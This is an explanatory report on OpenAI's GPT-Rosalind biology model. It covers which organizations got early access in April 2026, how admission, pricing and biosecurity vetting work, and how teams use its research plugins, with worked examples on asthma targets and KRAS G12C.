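# Early access to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind: which drug companies and research institutes had it, and what they planned to do with it

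## What is GPT-Rosalind, and which part of drug research is it for?

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of AI models for research in biology and drug discovery. OpenAI released the first model on April 16, 2026, to a limited set of organizations in the United States. It named four of them: the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. The series is named after Rosalind Franklin, the British chemist whose work helped reveal the structure of DNA.

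GPT-Rosalind was the first model that OpenAI built specifically for the life sciences, and the company aims it mainly at the research done before a drug reaches human trials. *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) lists two earlier partnerships between OpenAI and drug companies, one with Eli Lilly in 2024 on antimicrobials and another with Sanofi and the startup Formation Bio on tools for drug development.

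### From a target to an approved drug

A new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that researchers hope to act on to treat a disease. In some tumors, for example, a mutation has altered the protein KRAS at one position, and certain cancer drugs block the mutant protein by binding to a pocket in it. To choose a target, a team needs evidence that the protein contributes to the disease. This may come from patients' genetics, gene activity in diseased tissue, or experiments that switch the gene off. The team also needs some reason to think a drug could reach the protein.

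Next, researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target. They may screen a large collection of chemicals, or design an antibody or another protein. The first molecules that show an effect rarely make good drugs, so medicinal chemists change them piece by piece. They track how each change affects the molecule's potency and toxicity, and how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes it. Improving one property can worsen another. For example, a change that makes a molecule bind more tightly can also make it toxic or too hard to manufacture.

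Companies then test promising candidates in cells and animals to help judge whether a drug is safe to give to people. Everything up to this point counts as early-stage discovery, although companies often treat the last safety studies as a separate stage called preclinical development.

Human trials follow, normally in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for the first signs that the drug works in patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. If the results are good, the company applies for approval from a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration.

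OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) estimates that a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average to go from target discovery to US approval. Only one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. That rate counts only drugs that reach phase 1, so it leaves out projects that failed in the laboratory.

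### What a reasoning model is

An ordinary language model starts writing its answer at once, but a reasoning model first writes out intermediate working, sometimes at great length. It breaks the question into parts, tries an approach, checks the result, and may start over. This takes more time and computing power, so developers often let users choose how much working the model does. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the GPT series, notes that GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's general models, has such a setting. Between steps, a reasoning model can also use tools to search a database or to write and run a short program, then continue from the output.

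Developers usually specialize such a model for biology by training a general one further on biological problems. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, describes how one group did this for a model that predicts from a DNA sequence whether a genetic variant causes disease. The developers first gave the model worked examples to imitate. They then had it attempt each problem several times and adjusted it to make its better attempts more likely, a form of reinforcement learning. Another group had o4-mini, a general OpenAI model, write out solutions to questions about biological mechanisms, used a "judge" model to filter them, and trained a much smaller model on the rest.

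This kind of training can produce large gains on a narrow task. *PertReason* (2026) tested how well models can work out the effect of a perturbation, such as exposure to a chemical, on a cell in a particular state. Its two specialized models reached balanced accuracies of 0.679 and 0.708, against 0.386 for GPT-5.4 and 0.437 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rates on each of the possible answers, so always guessing the most common one scores no better than chance.) However, the GPT models had no search or outside databases, which a research team would normally supply.

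Some of the best-known AI systems in biology have much narrower uses than GPT-Rosalind. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and RFdiffusion generates shapes for new proteins. Neither can read a paper or advise a team on whether a protein is a sensible drug target. GPT-Rosalind takes questions in ordinary language and can pass the structural part of a problem to a specialized tool. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that a plugin released with GPT-Rosalind gives OpenAI's models access to tools including AlphaFold.

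This division of labor has become less clear since the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that the company's general GPT-6 models can design proteins with reasoning and code. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed 322 small proteins to bind to one of five targets, and 35 of them (10.9%) did, with at least one success for each target. The original RFdiffusion paper had reported 19% in a separate experiment. Specialized models still supplied the amino acid sequences for the GPT-6.2 designs and selected which ones went to the laboratory. In a second experiment, the GPT model itself rewrote the sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions bound. This work provides little direct evidence about GPT-Rosalind because OpenAI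 used its general models, but it suggests that a reasoning model may come to need fewer outside tools.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

OpenAI disclosed little about how it built the April model. In the launch announcement, it said the model was better at using scientific tools and had a deeper understanding of chemistry, protein engineering and genomics. It did not name the general model it started from, the data it used or the training method. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reported that the company had tuned the model for skepticism, to reduce overconfidence and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). That is a sensible aim in early discovery, where a laboratory could lose months of work if a model agrees too readily with a weak idea.

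OpenAI disclosed more about the next version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a document on the model's training, abilities and safeguards, OpenAI trained it incrementally from GPT-5.5, then the company's flagship reasoning model, on additional life sciences data. The two models perform about equally well outside biology. OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but to keep refusing malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. To compensate for the looser restrictions, the company relies mainly on vetting the organizations that use the model.

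OpenAI did not confirm in the announcement that it made the April model the same way from GPT-5.4, the general model it compared the new one with at launch.

In June, Buntz asked Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, what changes when the plugins run on GPT-Rosalind instead of the default model. Jiao answered that GPT-Rosalind brings deeper knowledge of biochemistry to interpreting results, but that the workflows also run well with GPT-5.5. On that account, GPT-Rosalind adds expertise to a general model that could already do much of the work.

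The version based on GPT-5.5 came out on June 3, 2026. On September 11 OpenAI ended the research preview, the trial period that had begun with the launch, and on October 30 it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for the next version. BioTender's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026) reported that another name, gpt-rosalind-discovery, appeared on OpenAI's price list in October with no explanation of how it differed.

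### What OpenAI launched in April 2026

Approved organizations could use the April model in ChatGPT, in Codex, and through OpenAI's API, which lets a company's own software send requests to the model. Codex is OpenAI's agent application, in which a model can write and run code and call outside tools. OpenAI also released the Life Sciences Research plugin, a free Codex add-on that connects models to more than 50 public biology databases and tools. Anyone could install the plugin and use it with OpenAI's general models, but only approved organizations could use it with GPT-Rosalind.

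OpenAI presented the model as an aid to biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. The company emphasized its use for synthesizing evidence, generating hypotheses, planning experiments and analyzing data.

For a team assessing a target, evidence synthesis might mean collecting what papers, genetic studies and databases report about a protein and working out where they disagree. A hypothesis might be that blocking the protein would slow the disease, but only in patients with a certain mutation. Experimental planning means deciding which cells to use, what to measure, what to compare it with, and which result would count against the hypothesis. Data analysis follows the experiment and often involves omics data, which are large-scale measurements of the genes, RNA, proteins or similar molecules in a sample. A single experiment can produce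 far more of these data than a person could read.

All four are desk work. The experiment comes between the planning and the analysis, and it still happens in a wet lab, where people or machines handle physical samples.

Researchers do this sort of desk work at every stage of drug development, including trials. It matters most at the start, when a team has many possible targets and little basis for choosing among them. According to BioTender, OpenAI's help center lists early discovery and hypothesis generation as the stage where the model is currently most valuable.

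### OpenAI's case for helping at the earliest stages

In its launch announcement, OpenAI argued that the difficulty of the science and the complexity of the research work both hold back the life sciences. Scientists have to move between a large literature, specialized databases, experimental results and changing hypotheses, work the company described as slow, fragmented and hard to scale. If a model speeds up this work, a team can explore more possibilities and may notice connections it would have missed. OpenAI believes these gains compound in later stages of research because they lead to better targets, stronger hypotheses and better experiments. It suggested that, over time, such systems could help organizations make discoveries otherwise out of reach, with a much higher rate of success.

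There are two claims here, one about speed and one about quality. The speed claim is limited because human trials and regulatory review take up much of the 10 to 15 years, and a faster literature review doesn't shorten them.

Improving the quality of early choices has more potential. If one drug in ten gets through trials, a company has to start trials of about ten drugs for each approval. If better early choices raised the rate from 10% to 12%, the company would need to start only about eight and would save the cost of the other two. These numbers are only an illustration, as OpenAI's announcement gave no figures for the compounding effect. Such figures would also be hard to produce soon, because a target that a team chose with the model's help in 2026 will probably not get its decisive test, in patients, for years.

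The benefit of better choices depends on why drugs fail. If a drug fails because its target had little to do with the disease, better evidence at the outset might have prevented the failure. A model that reads and reasons well would help less with drugs that fail because of side effects nobody could have predicted from the existing literature and data.

Compounding can also work against a project. In a passage about misuse risk in its June system card, OpenAI wrote that biological experiments are costly and iterative, and that errors compound across steps, so a single step with a low success rate can keep a project's overall chance of success low. This reasoning also applies to legitimate drug research. An excellent hypothesis is of limited use if chemists cannot find a molecule that acts on the target, or if a result in mice does not hold in people.

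At a press briefing the day before the launch, OpenAI stressed that the models should synthesize evidence, generate hypotheses and support analysis, but that they do not replace expert judgment or real-world validation, Axios reported. Validating a drug means testing it in the laboratory and then in human trials. When GPT-Rosalind came out in April 2026, only a few drugs discovered or designed by AI had reached clinical trials, and no drug that was fully the work of AI had made it through phase 3.

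## Who was given early access in April 2026, and on what conditions?

OpenAI's launch announcement named four customers "and others", so the list was incomplete. Axios reported the same four, as did Fierce Biotech's *OpenAI launches biotech-specific AI model dubbed GPT-Rosalind*. Several more organizations had some connection with the launch, but either the evidence that they were using the model is weaker or they had a different role.

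| Organization | What it is | Role in April 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amgen | Drug company | Customer | OpenAI |
| Moderna | Drug company | Customer | OpenAI |
| Thermo Fisher Scientific | Laboratory supplier | Customer | OpenAI |
| Allen Institute | Nonprofit research institute | Customer | OpenAI |
| Oracle Health and Life Sciences | Software business | Customer or partner | The Decoder only |
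| NVIDIA | Chipmaker | Customer or partner | The Decoder only |
| Benchling | Maker of laboratory software | Customer or partner | The Decoder only |
| UCSF School of Pharmacy | University school in San Francisco | Customer or partner | The Decoder only |
| Novo Nordisk | Danish drug company | Disputable: OpenAI named it as a user in June | The Decoder for April |
| Dyno Therapeutics | Gene therapy company | Helped evaluate the model | OpenAI |
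| Los Alamos National Laboratory | US government laboratory | Research partner | OpenAI |
| McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Bain | Consultancies | Advisers to customers | OpenAI |

### The less certain names

At launch, The Decoder reported that nine customers and partners were already working with GPT-Rosalind. Four were those OpenAI had named, and the other five were Oracle, NVIDIA, Benchling, the UCSF School of Pharmacy and Novo Nordisk. The Decoder did not say where its list came from, and none of those five appears in the text of OpenAI's announcement.

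The longer list could still be right. OpenAI wrote that, besides drug companies and research customers, it was working with "life sciences technology organizations", which it did not name. That description would fit Benchling, whose software many laboratories use to record their experiments, and perhaps Oracle and NVIDIA too. But a technology company might be listed because it was connecting its product to the model, without using the model for its own research. The Decoder listed customers and partners together, so its list does not show which of the two these companies were.

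Dyno Therapeutics worked with OpenAI to test the model using unpublished RNA sequences, but this does not show that Dyno's scientists used GPT-Rosalind in their daily work. OpenAI described its partnership with Los Alamos as ongoing research on how AI can guide the design of proteins and catalysts, and did not say that the laboratory was using GPT-Rosalind for it. The three consultancies' role was to help customers find uses for the model and fit it into their existing systems.

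Neither OpenAI's announcement nor The Decoder's longer list names Genentech, a biotechnology company owned by Roche, or Retro Biosciences, a longevity startup that had worked with OpenAI before. No first-hand source places either company in the April group.

### Why Novo Nordisk belongs apart

Novo Nordisk's early-access status is the easiest to get wrong, because the company signed a large deal with OpenAI in the week GPT-Rosalind launched. LabCritics' *OpenAI Enters the AI-Bio Arms Race with GPT-Rosalind* (2026) put the launch two days after the deal, which dates the deal to April 14. The deal covered OpenAI's technology in general, and pharmaphorum's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind, its drug discovery AI* described it as covering the company's operations "from drug discovery to commercial". According to Fierce Biotech, the research part involved analyzing complex datasets, identifying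 promising drug candidates and shortening development times.

OpenAI's general models can also analyze data and search the literature, so a company could do both without GPT-Rosalind. In April, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to customers in the United States, and Novo Nordisk is based in Denmark. An American branch might have qualified, which would explain The Decoder's list, but OpenAI did not say so at the time.

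OpenAI named Novo Nordisk as a user on June 3, when it opened the model to organizations in other countries, and *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* presents the company's use of the model as part of that expansion. Even then, Mishal Patel, who leads AI and digital innovation in Novo Nordisk's research division, welcomed the chance to "explore" how GPT-Rosalind could support drug discovery, which sounds like the start of a project. The Korean version of OpenAI's Rosalind product page also quotes Novo Nordisk's chief executive, Mike Doustdar, as saying that the partnership will help turn the company's scale into faster research and business execution. He is talking about the whole partnership, so the quotation doesn't show when the company got access to GPT-Rosalind.

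On this evidence, Novo Nordisk was an OpenAI partner in April and a GPT-Rosalind user by June.

### How an organization got in

In April, only US organizations with an Enterprise account, OpenAI's subscription for large organizations, could get the model. They could request access, and OpenAI then put them through what it called a qualification and safety review. OpenAI had evidently chosen its first four customers before announcing this process, since their names were in the announcement. LabCritics described the early users as a small number of invited researchers and institutions.

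OpenAI judged applicants on three principles:

- **Beneficial use.** The organization had to be doing legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit. Axios reported that OpenAI would reserve access for those working to improve human health.
- **Governance and safety oversight.** It needed rules and staff in place to keep its research within the law and to prevent misuse of the model.
- **Controlled access.** It had to restrict the model to approved users, working in a secure and well-managed computer environment.

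Under the third principle, an approved company's employees could use GPT-Rosalind only if the company had put them on its list of approved users. A chemist at Amgen, for instance, had to be on Amgen's list.

OpenAI said little in April about how it checked whether applicants met these conditions. Its June system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gives more detail, although the procedure may have changed between the two versions. According to OpenAI, reviewers assess whether an applicant has a genuine life sciences mission, a credible use for the model, proper research oversight, and the ability to control who uses the model. OpenAI also verifies that applicants outside government are real businesses and screens them for compliance problems. These checks are meant to catch fraudulent applicants and those that OpenAI could not hold to account.

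An approved customer must give each user no more access than the work requires, train new users, and remove those who no longer need the model. It must also guard against misuse by approved employees.

OpenAI monitors customers for misuse after giving them access. It uses automated classifiers, signals from the account or organization, and information from the customer, and sometimes has a specialist review activity that looks risky. If it finds a problem, it can ask for an explanation, require the customer to fix its security, or restrict or end the customer's access. OpenAI approves each organization for a particular purpose, so a change in how the customer uses the model can also prompt a review. How closely OpenAI can review activity depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information OpenAI can see.

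### What the preview cost

In April, The Decoder and IT Brief New Zealand reported that using GPT-Rosalind during the research preview did not count against the credits or tokens a customer had already bought. (Tokens are the small pieces of text by which OpenAI measures and bills usage.) IT Brief New Zealand added that OpenAI had set limits to prevent abuse and would announce prices and wider availability later. OpenAI has since edited its launch page, which now opens with a note about the end of the preview and no longer mentions the free use.

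The early partners could try the model on long, expensive tasks without paying extra for each one. They still needed an Enterprise account, and their staff had to set the model up and check its work. Use during the free period is a poor guide to demand, because a team may run an analysis out of curiosity when it is free and drop it once there is a price.

OpenAI ended the preview on September 11 and began charging on October 5. Rates depend on the model and on the customer's agreement with OpenAI. The newest model, GPT-Rosalind-6, has different standard rates from the earlier 5.5 models.

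### How admission works now

By the autumn, OpenAI had turned the review into a longer procedure with an online application. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page, sets out the steps for a company or institution:

1. A member of the organization with authority to represent it signs in and verifies the organization.
2. That person describes the research and the intended use, goes over the options for handling data, and submits the application.
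3. OpenAI reviews it and decides what kind of access the organization qualifies for.
4. An owner or administrator of the organization's account accepts the terms, acknowledges the prices and authorizes activation.
5. The organization gives the model to its approved users. In Enterprise accounts, OpenAI tells administrators to leave it switched off for everyone else.

Access now has two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. It uses the 5.5 model with its own safeguards, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. Research is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work and includes the 5.5 and 6 versions. An organization with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access. The tiers probably explain the name gpt-rosalind-discovery, which BioTender noticed on OpenAI's price list in October.

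Access through the API requires a separate approval, and customers may use it only for internal research tools. Under the current rules, Thermo Fisher, for example, could build GPT-Rosalind into software for its own scientists, but not into the products it sells to other laboratories.

Drug companies also care about how their data is handled, since an unpublished target or molecule can be very valuable to a competitor. OpenAI says that by default it does not train its models on data from Enterprise customers. But approval for GPT-Rosalind does not include OpenAI's strictest privacy options, such as Zero Data Retention, which companies have to arrange separately.

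### Why OpenAI restricted access

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can be used to treat disease or to cause it. Axios reported at the launch that researchers had warned that people could use AI models trained on biological data to help design dangerous pathogens. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences products, told reporters that the restrictions were meant to get as much use from the model as possible while reducing the potential for misuse. In June, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) also described both the medical promise and the risks of these capabilities.

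The June system card gives a more exact reason. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling models that could contribute to severe harm. The rating calls for strong safeguards, but it does not by itself explain the restricted access, because OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 the same rating and still released it widely.

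The two models differ mainly in which questions they will answer, because OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to take on sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that can stop its widely available flagship models partway through a risky answer. These changes make vetting customers more important.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of OpenAI's tests of risky capabilities. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses about ten times as much computing power per answer, did better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in some areas. OpenAI says it did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or on making biological threats. These results suggest that the extra risk comes more from how readily the model answers than from its knowledge, which is a fair reason to be careful about who gets access.

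A drug company can pass every vetting check and still employ someone who intends harm, or have an employee's password stolen. OpenAI's requirements on insiders and user accounts address these risks, but they depend on how well each customer carries them out, and monitoring may catch misuse only after the model has answered.

Trusted access limits who can use a model after it is trained, but some scientists want controls earlier. Axios reported that an international group of more than 100 had called for tighter control of the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI systems. Leaving out the most dangerous data should make it harder for any user, including an approved one, to get dangerous information from the model. OpenAI's choice not to train specifically on virology is a partial step toward this, but the company has not published a list of the data it used, so outsiders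 cannot check how much dangerous data was left out.

OpenAI kept the same general approach for GPT-Rosalind-6. The system card addendum covers trust-based access and safeguards in the model's behavior and the surrounding system. It also covers new tests of biological capability, along with cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### Who was left out, and what changed

The April rules excluded many researchers who had no intention of misusing the model. A university laboratory or small biotech company without an Enterprise account could not get access, and neither could anyone outside the United States, however good their safety record. At least one nonprofit, the Allen Institute, got access, but it is large and well funded.

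Biosecurity justifies these rules only in part. Requiring secure accounts and proper oversight is reasonable, and large organizations are quicker to check because they usually have both already. But being small or foreign does not make a laboratory dangerous. If early access to the model has any value, the rules gave an advantage to organizations that already had plenty of money and staff. In July, OpenAI's own *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) made a similar point, arguing against letting a few firms and rich laboratories get most of the benefit of advanced AI.

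Researchers without access could still use the free Life Sciences Research plugin with OpenAI's general models. They missed any extra capability GPT-Rosalind had, and the general models were more likely to decline difficult biology questions.

OpenAI widened access in several steps over the next six months. The first, on May 29, was Rosalind Biodefense, a program for developers working on defenses against pandemics and biological attacks. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) described it as sponsored access for vetted outside developers. They can use the model for free through the API for work such as tracking outbreaks, modeling how a disease spreads and developing countermeasures, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. Academic groups, nonprofits and companies can apply from any country.

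On the same day, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to selected parts of the US government and allied partners working on public health and biodefense. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names three institutions in connection with this work:

- **Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory** was examining how AI tools could help its scientists interpret data and find better candidates for medical countermeasures.
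- **Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory** intended to build GPT-Rosalind into a system for screening altered enzymes.
- **The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)**, an international organization with headquarters in Norway, was to get access for its effort to develop vaccines within 100 days of a new threat.

None of these belongs in the April roster, although all three had a connection to GPT-Rosalind within about six weeks of the launch.

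The June 3 update removed the two broadest restrictions. OpenAI began accepting eligible organizations worldwide and offered those without an Enterprise account an OpenAI-managed workspace. This particularly helped smaller companies, which no longer had to buy a large subscription before applying. They still had to pass the same three tests, and the model remained in research preview, as IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported.

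When the preview ended in September, GPT-Rosalind became a regular product, but customers still had to qualify for it. Charges began on October 5, so a laboratory with a small grant might now be eligible but unable to afford much use.

Ten days later OpenAI introduced the Rosalind Academic Plan. In *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, OpenAI said it wanted to help more academic scientists use the model, and offered eligible laboratories sponsored access. The Chinese news service Sina Finance (新浪财经) reported in *OpenAI：Rosalind 学术计划提供最多 30 个* (2026) that the plan provides up to 30 free seats for 12 months. Thirty seats would be enough for most individual research groups.

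According to OpenAI's help page, the offer is only for laboratories at US universities, and the head of the laboratory or another designated leader has to apply. Approval covers only that laboratory. If the university already has an Enterprise agreement, the laboratory has to request access through that agreement. The plan does not include the API, so a laboratory cannot use its free seats to connect GPT-Rosalind to its own software through the API. The data protections in Enterprise contracts do not automatically apply either, which could be a problem for a laboratory that works with patients' data or has a commercial partner.

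The Academic Plan is also separate from the program that OpenAI announced in July, which offers 100,000 academic researchers free use of its general models. By August 10, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for that program, representing up to 65,000 researchers, and was planning a lottery for the first 10,000 places.

By December, OpenAI had answered much but not all of the objection about exclusion. A small company in Europe can apply, and an American university laboratory may get a year of free use. A university laboratory in another country can apply through an institutional agreement but does not qualify for the free academic seats, unless its work fits the biodefense program. A researcher without an organization still has no obvious way to get access.

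OpenAI has also partly returned to April's exclusivity with its newest model, GPT-Rosalind-6. In September, it wrote that all eligible organizations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models as they came out. Yet it has made this one available only to "a limited set" of organizations with Research approval, and it does not name them on its help page. The others, including every organization in the Discovery tier, still have the 5.5 model.

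## How does a research team put the model to work?

Research teams can use GPT-Rosalind through ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's API. The three suit different kinds of work, mainly because the model can do different things in each besides answer questions.

### ChatGPT, Codex and the API

A scientist opens the approved workspace in ChatGPT, turns on the skills needed for the task and picks GPT-Rosalind from a menu. A skill is a set of written instructions for one kind of task, often with a small program attached. ChatGPT suits questions a scientist can work through by reading and discussion, such as what researchers know about a protein or why an experiment might have failed.

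Codex is better for working with files and programs because the model can run its own code there and fix mistakes. Biological datasets are often too large to paste into a conversation, so OpenAI advises teams to leave the raw files in storage and tell the model where to find them. The model then runs an analysis to answer one specific question and reads only the result. For example, it might reduce measurements from 100,000 cells to a list of 50 genes. The scientist also sees only the short list, so someone has to check the code or the intermediate files to catch a mistake in the analysis.

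The API is for organizations with their own software developers, who could add GPT-Rosalind to a program the chemists already use or have it go through new assay results every night. (An assay is a laboratory test that measures something, such as how strongly a compound blocks a protein.) On its product page, *Rosalind*, OpenAI recommends the API for internal tools and for workflows that need formal controls.

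The newest version, which OpenAI's help page lists as GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available in Codex, through the API and in a part of OpenAI's software called Work, but not in ordinary chats. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Perhaps ordinary chats are of little use for a model meant for long tasks with many tools.

OpenAI considers GPT-Rosalind best suited to computational biologists, bioinformaticians (who analyze biological data with software) and biologists in early discovery. The first two groups can usually read the code the model writes. A laboratory biologist who can't read it may gain more, because the model makes it possible to run kinds of analysis they couldn't do alone, but they will need a colleague to check the work.

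### How the Life Sciences Research plugin finds evidence

The plugin is a package of skills, many of which cover a single source. OpenAI's *biorxiv-skill*, for instance, covers only bioRxiv and medRxiv, two websites where researchers post papers before peer review. It includes a short program that sends requests to the sites, along with rules for using it. The model should start with about ten results, take one page at a time and, in a long conversation, repeat a request instead of relying on older output. The skill returns short summaries of a paper's details, so a scientist still has to check whether the model has read the methods.

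Most research questions need several sources. For these the plugin has a "router" skill, and Tessl's *research-router-skill*, a copy of OpenAI's file on a website that catalogs skills, sets out the procedure:

1. The model works out which kinds of evidence the question needs, normally one to three.
2. It pins down the exact genes, diseases or compounds in the question. Scientists often call the protein made from the gene IL1RL1 "ST2", for example, so a search for one name can miss papers that use the other.
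3. It picks the smallest set of skills that can answer the question.
4. It collects the evidence.
5. It writes a short answer with the main evidence, the caveats and suggestions for what to look up next.

If the question can be split into separate parts, the model can start subagents, copies of itself that each work on one part. Each subagent reports what it checked, what it found, the main caveats and its sources. The coordinating agent then has to resolve any contradictions between their reports.

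The skills connect to the databases below, among others. The questions are illustrations of what a scientist might ask.

| Database | What it holds | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Open Targets | Evidence linking genes to diseases | What connects this protein to asthma? |
| GWAS Catalog | Genetic variants that large studies have linked to traits and diseases | Do variants near this gene change the risk of the disease? |
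| gnomAD | Genetic variants found in large populations | How many people live with a damaged copy of this gene? |
| GTEx | Gene activity in different human tissues | Which other organs might a drug against this target affect? |
| UniProt | Protein sequences and functions | What does this protein normally do? |
| Protein Data Bank | Protein structures from experiments | Has anyone solved the structure with a drug attached? |
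| ChEMBL | Measured effects of drug-like compounds | Which known molecules block this protein, and how strongly? |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Registered human trials | Has anyone tested a drug against this target in patients? |
| PubMed | Biomedical papers | Have other laboratories repeated the key experiment? |

Looking up a record is safer than relying on what a model learned in training, because the scientist can open the same record. But the databases have gaps. A search may find no link between a gene and a disease only because nobody has studied it, or because the studies included too few people of a particular ancestry. OpenAI instructs the model to state important limitations like these.

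In *As OpenAI releases GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Buntz (2026) describes trying the AlphaFold and PubMed tools on launch day. He had no access to GPT-Rosalind, so he used Codex with GPT-5.4. In about 11 minutes, Codex built a web page that takes a protein's UniProt number and shows its predicted structure in 3D, colored by AlphaFold's confidence score for each part. A second page, which took about 7 minutes, plots PubMed search results by year and type of evidence. To test its work, Codex first tried three well-known proteins and checked that the 3D image wasn't blank. It also fixed a chart that looked squashed on a phone screen.

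Those checks show that the software ran, but they would not catch a paper placed in the wrong evidence category. A scientist relying on the map would have to open some of the papers to check their categories.

In June, Yunyun Wang told Buntz that users could expect better and more consistent results when GPT-Rosalind runs the plugins. OpenAI said in its launch video that it had trained the model on when to use each skill and how to combine the results, which may be one reason.

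### Comparing three targets for asthma

OpenAI's *Prioritize drug targets* contains a complete request that a team could copy to have Codex compare three possible targets for an asthma drug. Two of them, TSLP and IL33, are signaling proteins that promote inflammation in the airways, and the third, IL1RL1, is the receptor that IL33 acts on.

The request divides the work into six "lanes" of evidence, which subagents work on in parallel. One lane covers human genetics. In another, subagents look for the same genetic links in large health studies from Finland, the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan. The other four cover broader evidence tying each target to asthma, earlier drugs and trials, papers and public datasets, and the tissues and cells in which each gene is active.

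Each of the three targets gets a score from 1 to 5 in each lane. The request also requires Codex to separate evidence on asthma from evidence on other allergic conditions, since a gene can matter for one and not another. Codex then produces a table of the scores, a final ranking with a confidence assessment, and two charts. The scientist reviews the ranking alongside the raw data saved from the searches.

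The lanes overlap more than they appear to in the request, so a scientist who added up the scores would count some evidence twice. Three of the six use Open Targets, which combines genetic studies, drug data and papers from other sources, so one genetic study could raise a target's score in several lanes. IL33 and IL1RL1 are also two parts of the same signal, so good evidence for one partly supports the other.

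The ranking also depends on what the company wants. Tezepelumab, a drug against TSLP, is already on the market for severe asthma. That is strong evidence that the target works, so TSLP should do well in the lane for earlier drugs. But a company looking for a new kind of treatment might count the existing drug against TSLP. Whoever writes the request has to decide whether an existing drug counts for or against a target, and tell the model.

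In its launch video, which shows the same comparison, OpenAI says that separate subagents keep the lines of evidence "unbiased" until the final synthesis. Separation does stop a strong result in one line of evidence from influencing the analysis of the others, but the subagents are copies of the same model and are likely to share its blind spots. OpenAI advertises that Rosalind lets each scientist "become their own research team". However, one scientist with six subagents loses some of the useful disagreement that can arise between people with different training, such as a geneticist and a chemist.

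A useful comparison also has to allow for all three targets being weak. OpenAI tuned the April model for skepticism, as heise online reported, but the company's launch announcement gives no measure of how often the model rejects a poor target. Joy Jiao and Wang did not mention this tuning in their June interview.

The router's instructions require the model not to overstate causes when the evidence shows only an association. In exploratory work, it must also separate evidence that supports a conclusion from evidence that is only suggestive, missing or contradictory. A team could test how well this works by including a target it has already abandoned, without saying so. The reasons would have to be unpublished, or the model could look them up.

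### From tumor DNA to KRAS G12C

In June 2026, OpenAI published a demonstration in which GPT-Rosalind uses two plugins, Life Sciences Research and Life Sciences NGS Analysis, to study a cancer mutation. NGS stands for next-generation sequencing, which reads huge numbers of DNA or RNA fragments at once.

The data come from a liquid biopsy, a test that looks for traces of a tumor in a blood sample. Tumor cells release short pieces of DNA, called circulating tumor DNA (ctDNA), into the blood. Before GPT-Rosalind gets the data, a laboratory sequences the DNA and other software turns the result into records of the mutations in each sample. If that software misses a mutation, the model cannot recover it from the records.

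The sequencing plugin turns the records into an interactive notebook, a document that combines code, charts and text. The charts show the most common cancer types in the data and the genes mutated in the most samples. The notebook highlights recurring mutations, mutations found in only a small share of the DNA, and changes in samples over time.

Rare mutations need the most care. A mutation in 0.2% of the DNA fragments could be an early sign that the tumor is becoming resistant to a drug, but it could also be a sequencing error. Aging blood cells pick up mutations too, and their DNA can look as if it came from the tumor. A scientist would check how many fragments contain the mutation and, if possible, compare it with DNA from the patient's white blood cells.

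These findings lead the investigation to KRAS G12C, a mutation in KRAS, a protein that helps signal cells to grow. The amino acid at position 12 has changed from glycine (G) to cysteine (C), which helps keep the growth signal on. A person should then check whether this mutation is the right choice for the case. It may be common across a group of samples but absent in the patient who needs treatment. The model might also choose KRAS because so many papers discuss it, and miss a less familiar mutation that matters more.

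The research plugin then collects evidence, with sources, on the target, the drugs that inhibit it and the ways tumors become resistant. Two drugs for this mutation, sotorasib and adagrasib, attach permanently to the cysteine. Some tumors become resistant through another change in KRAS that stops the drug from binding, while others turn on a different growth signal.

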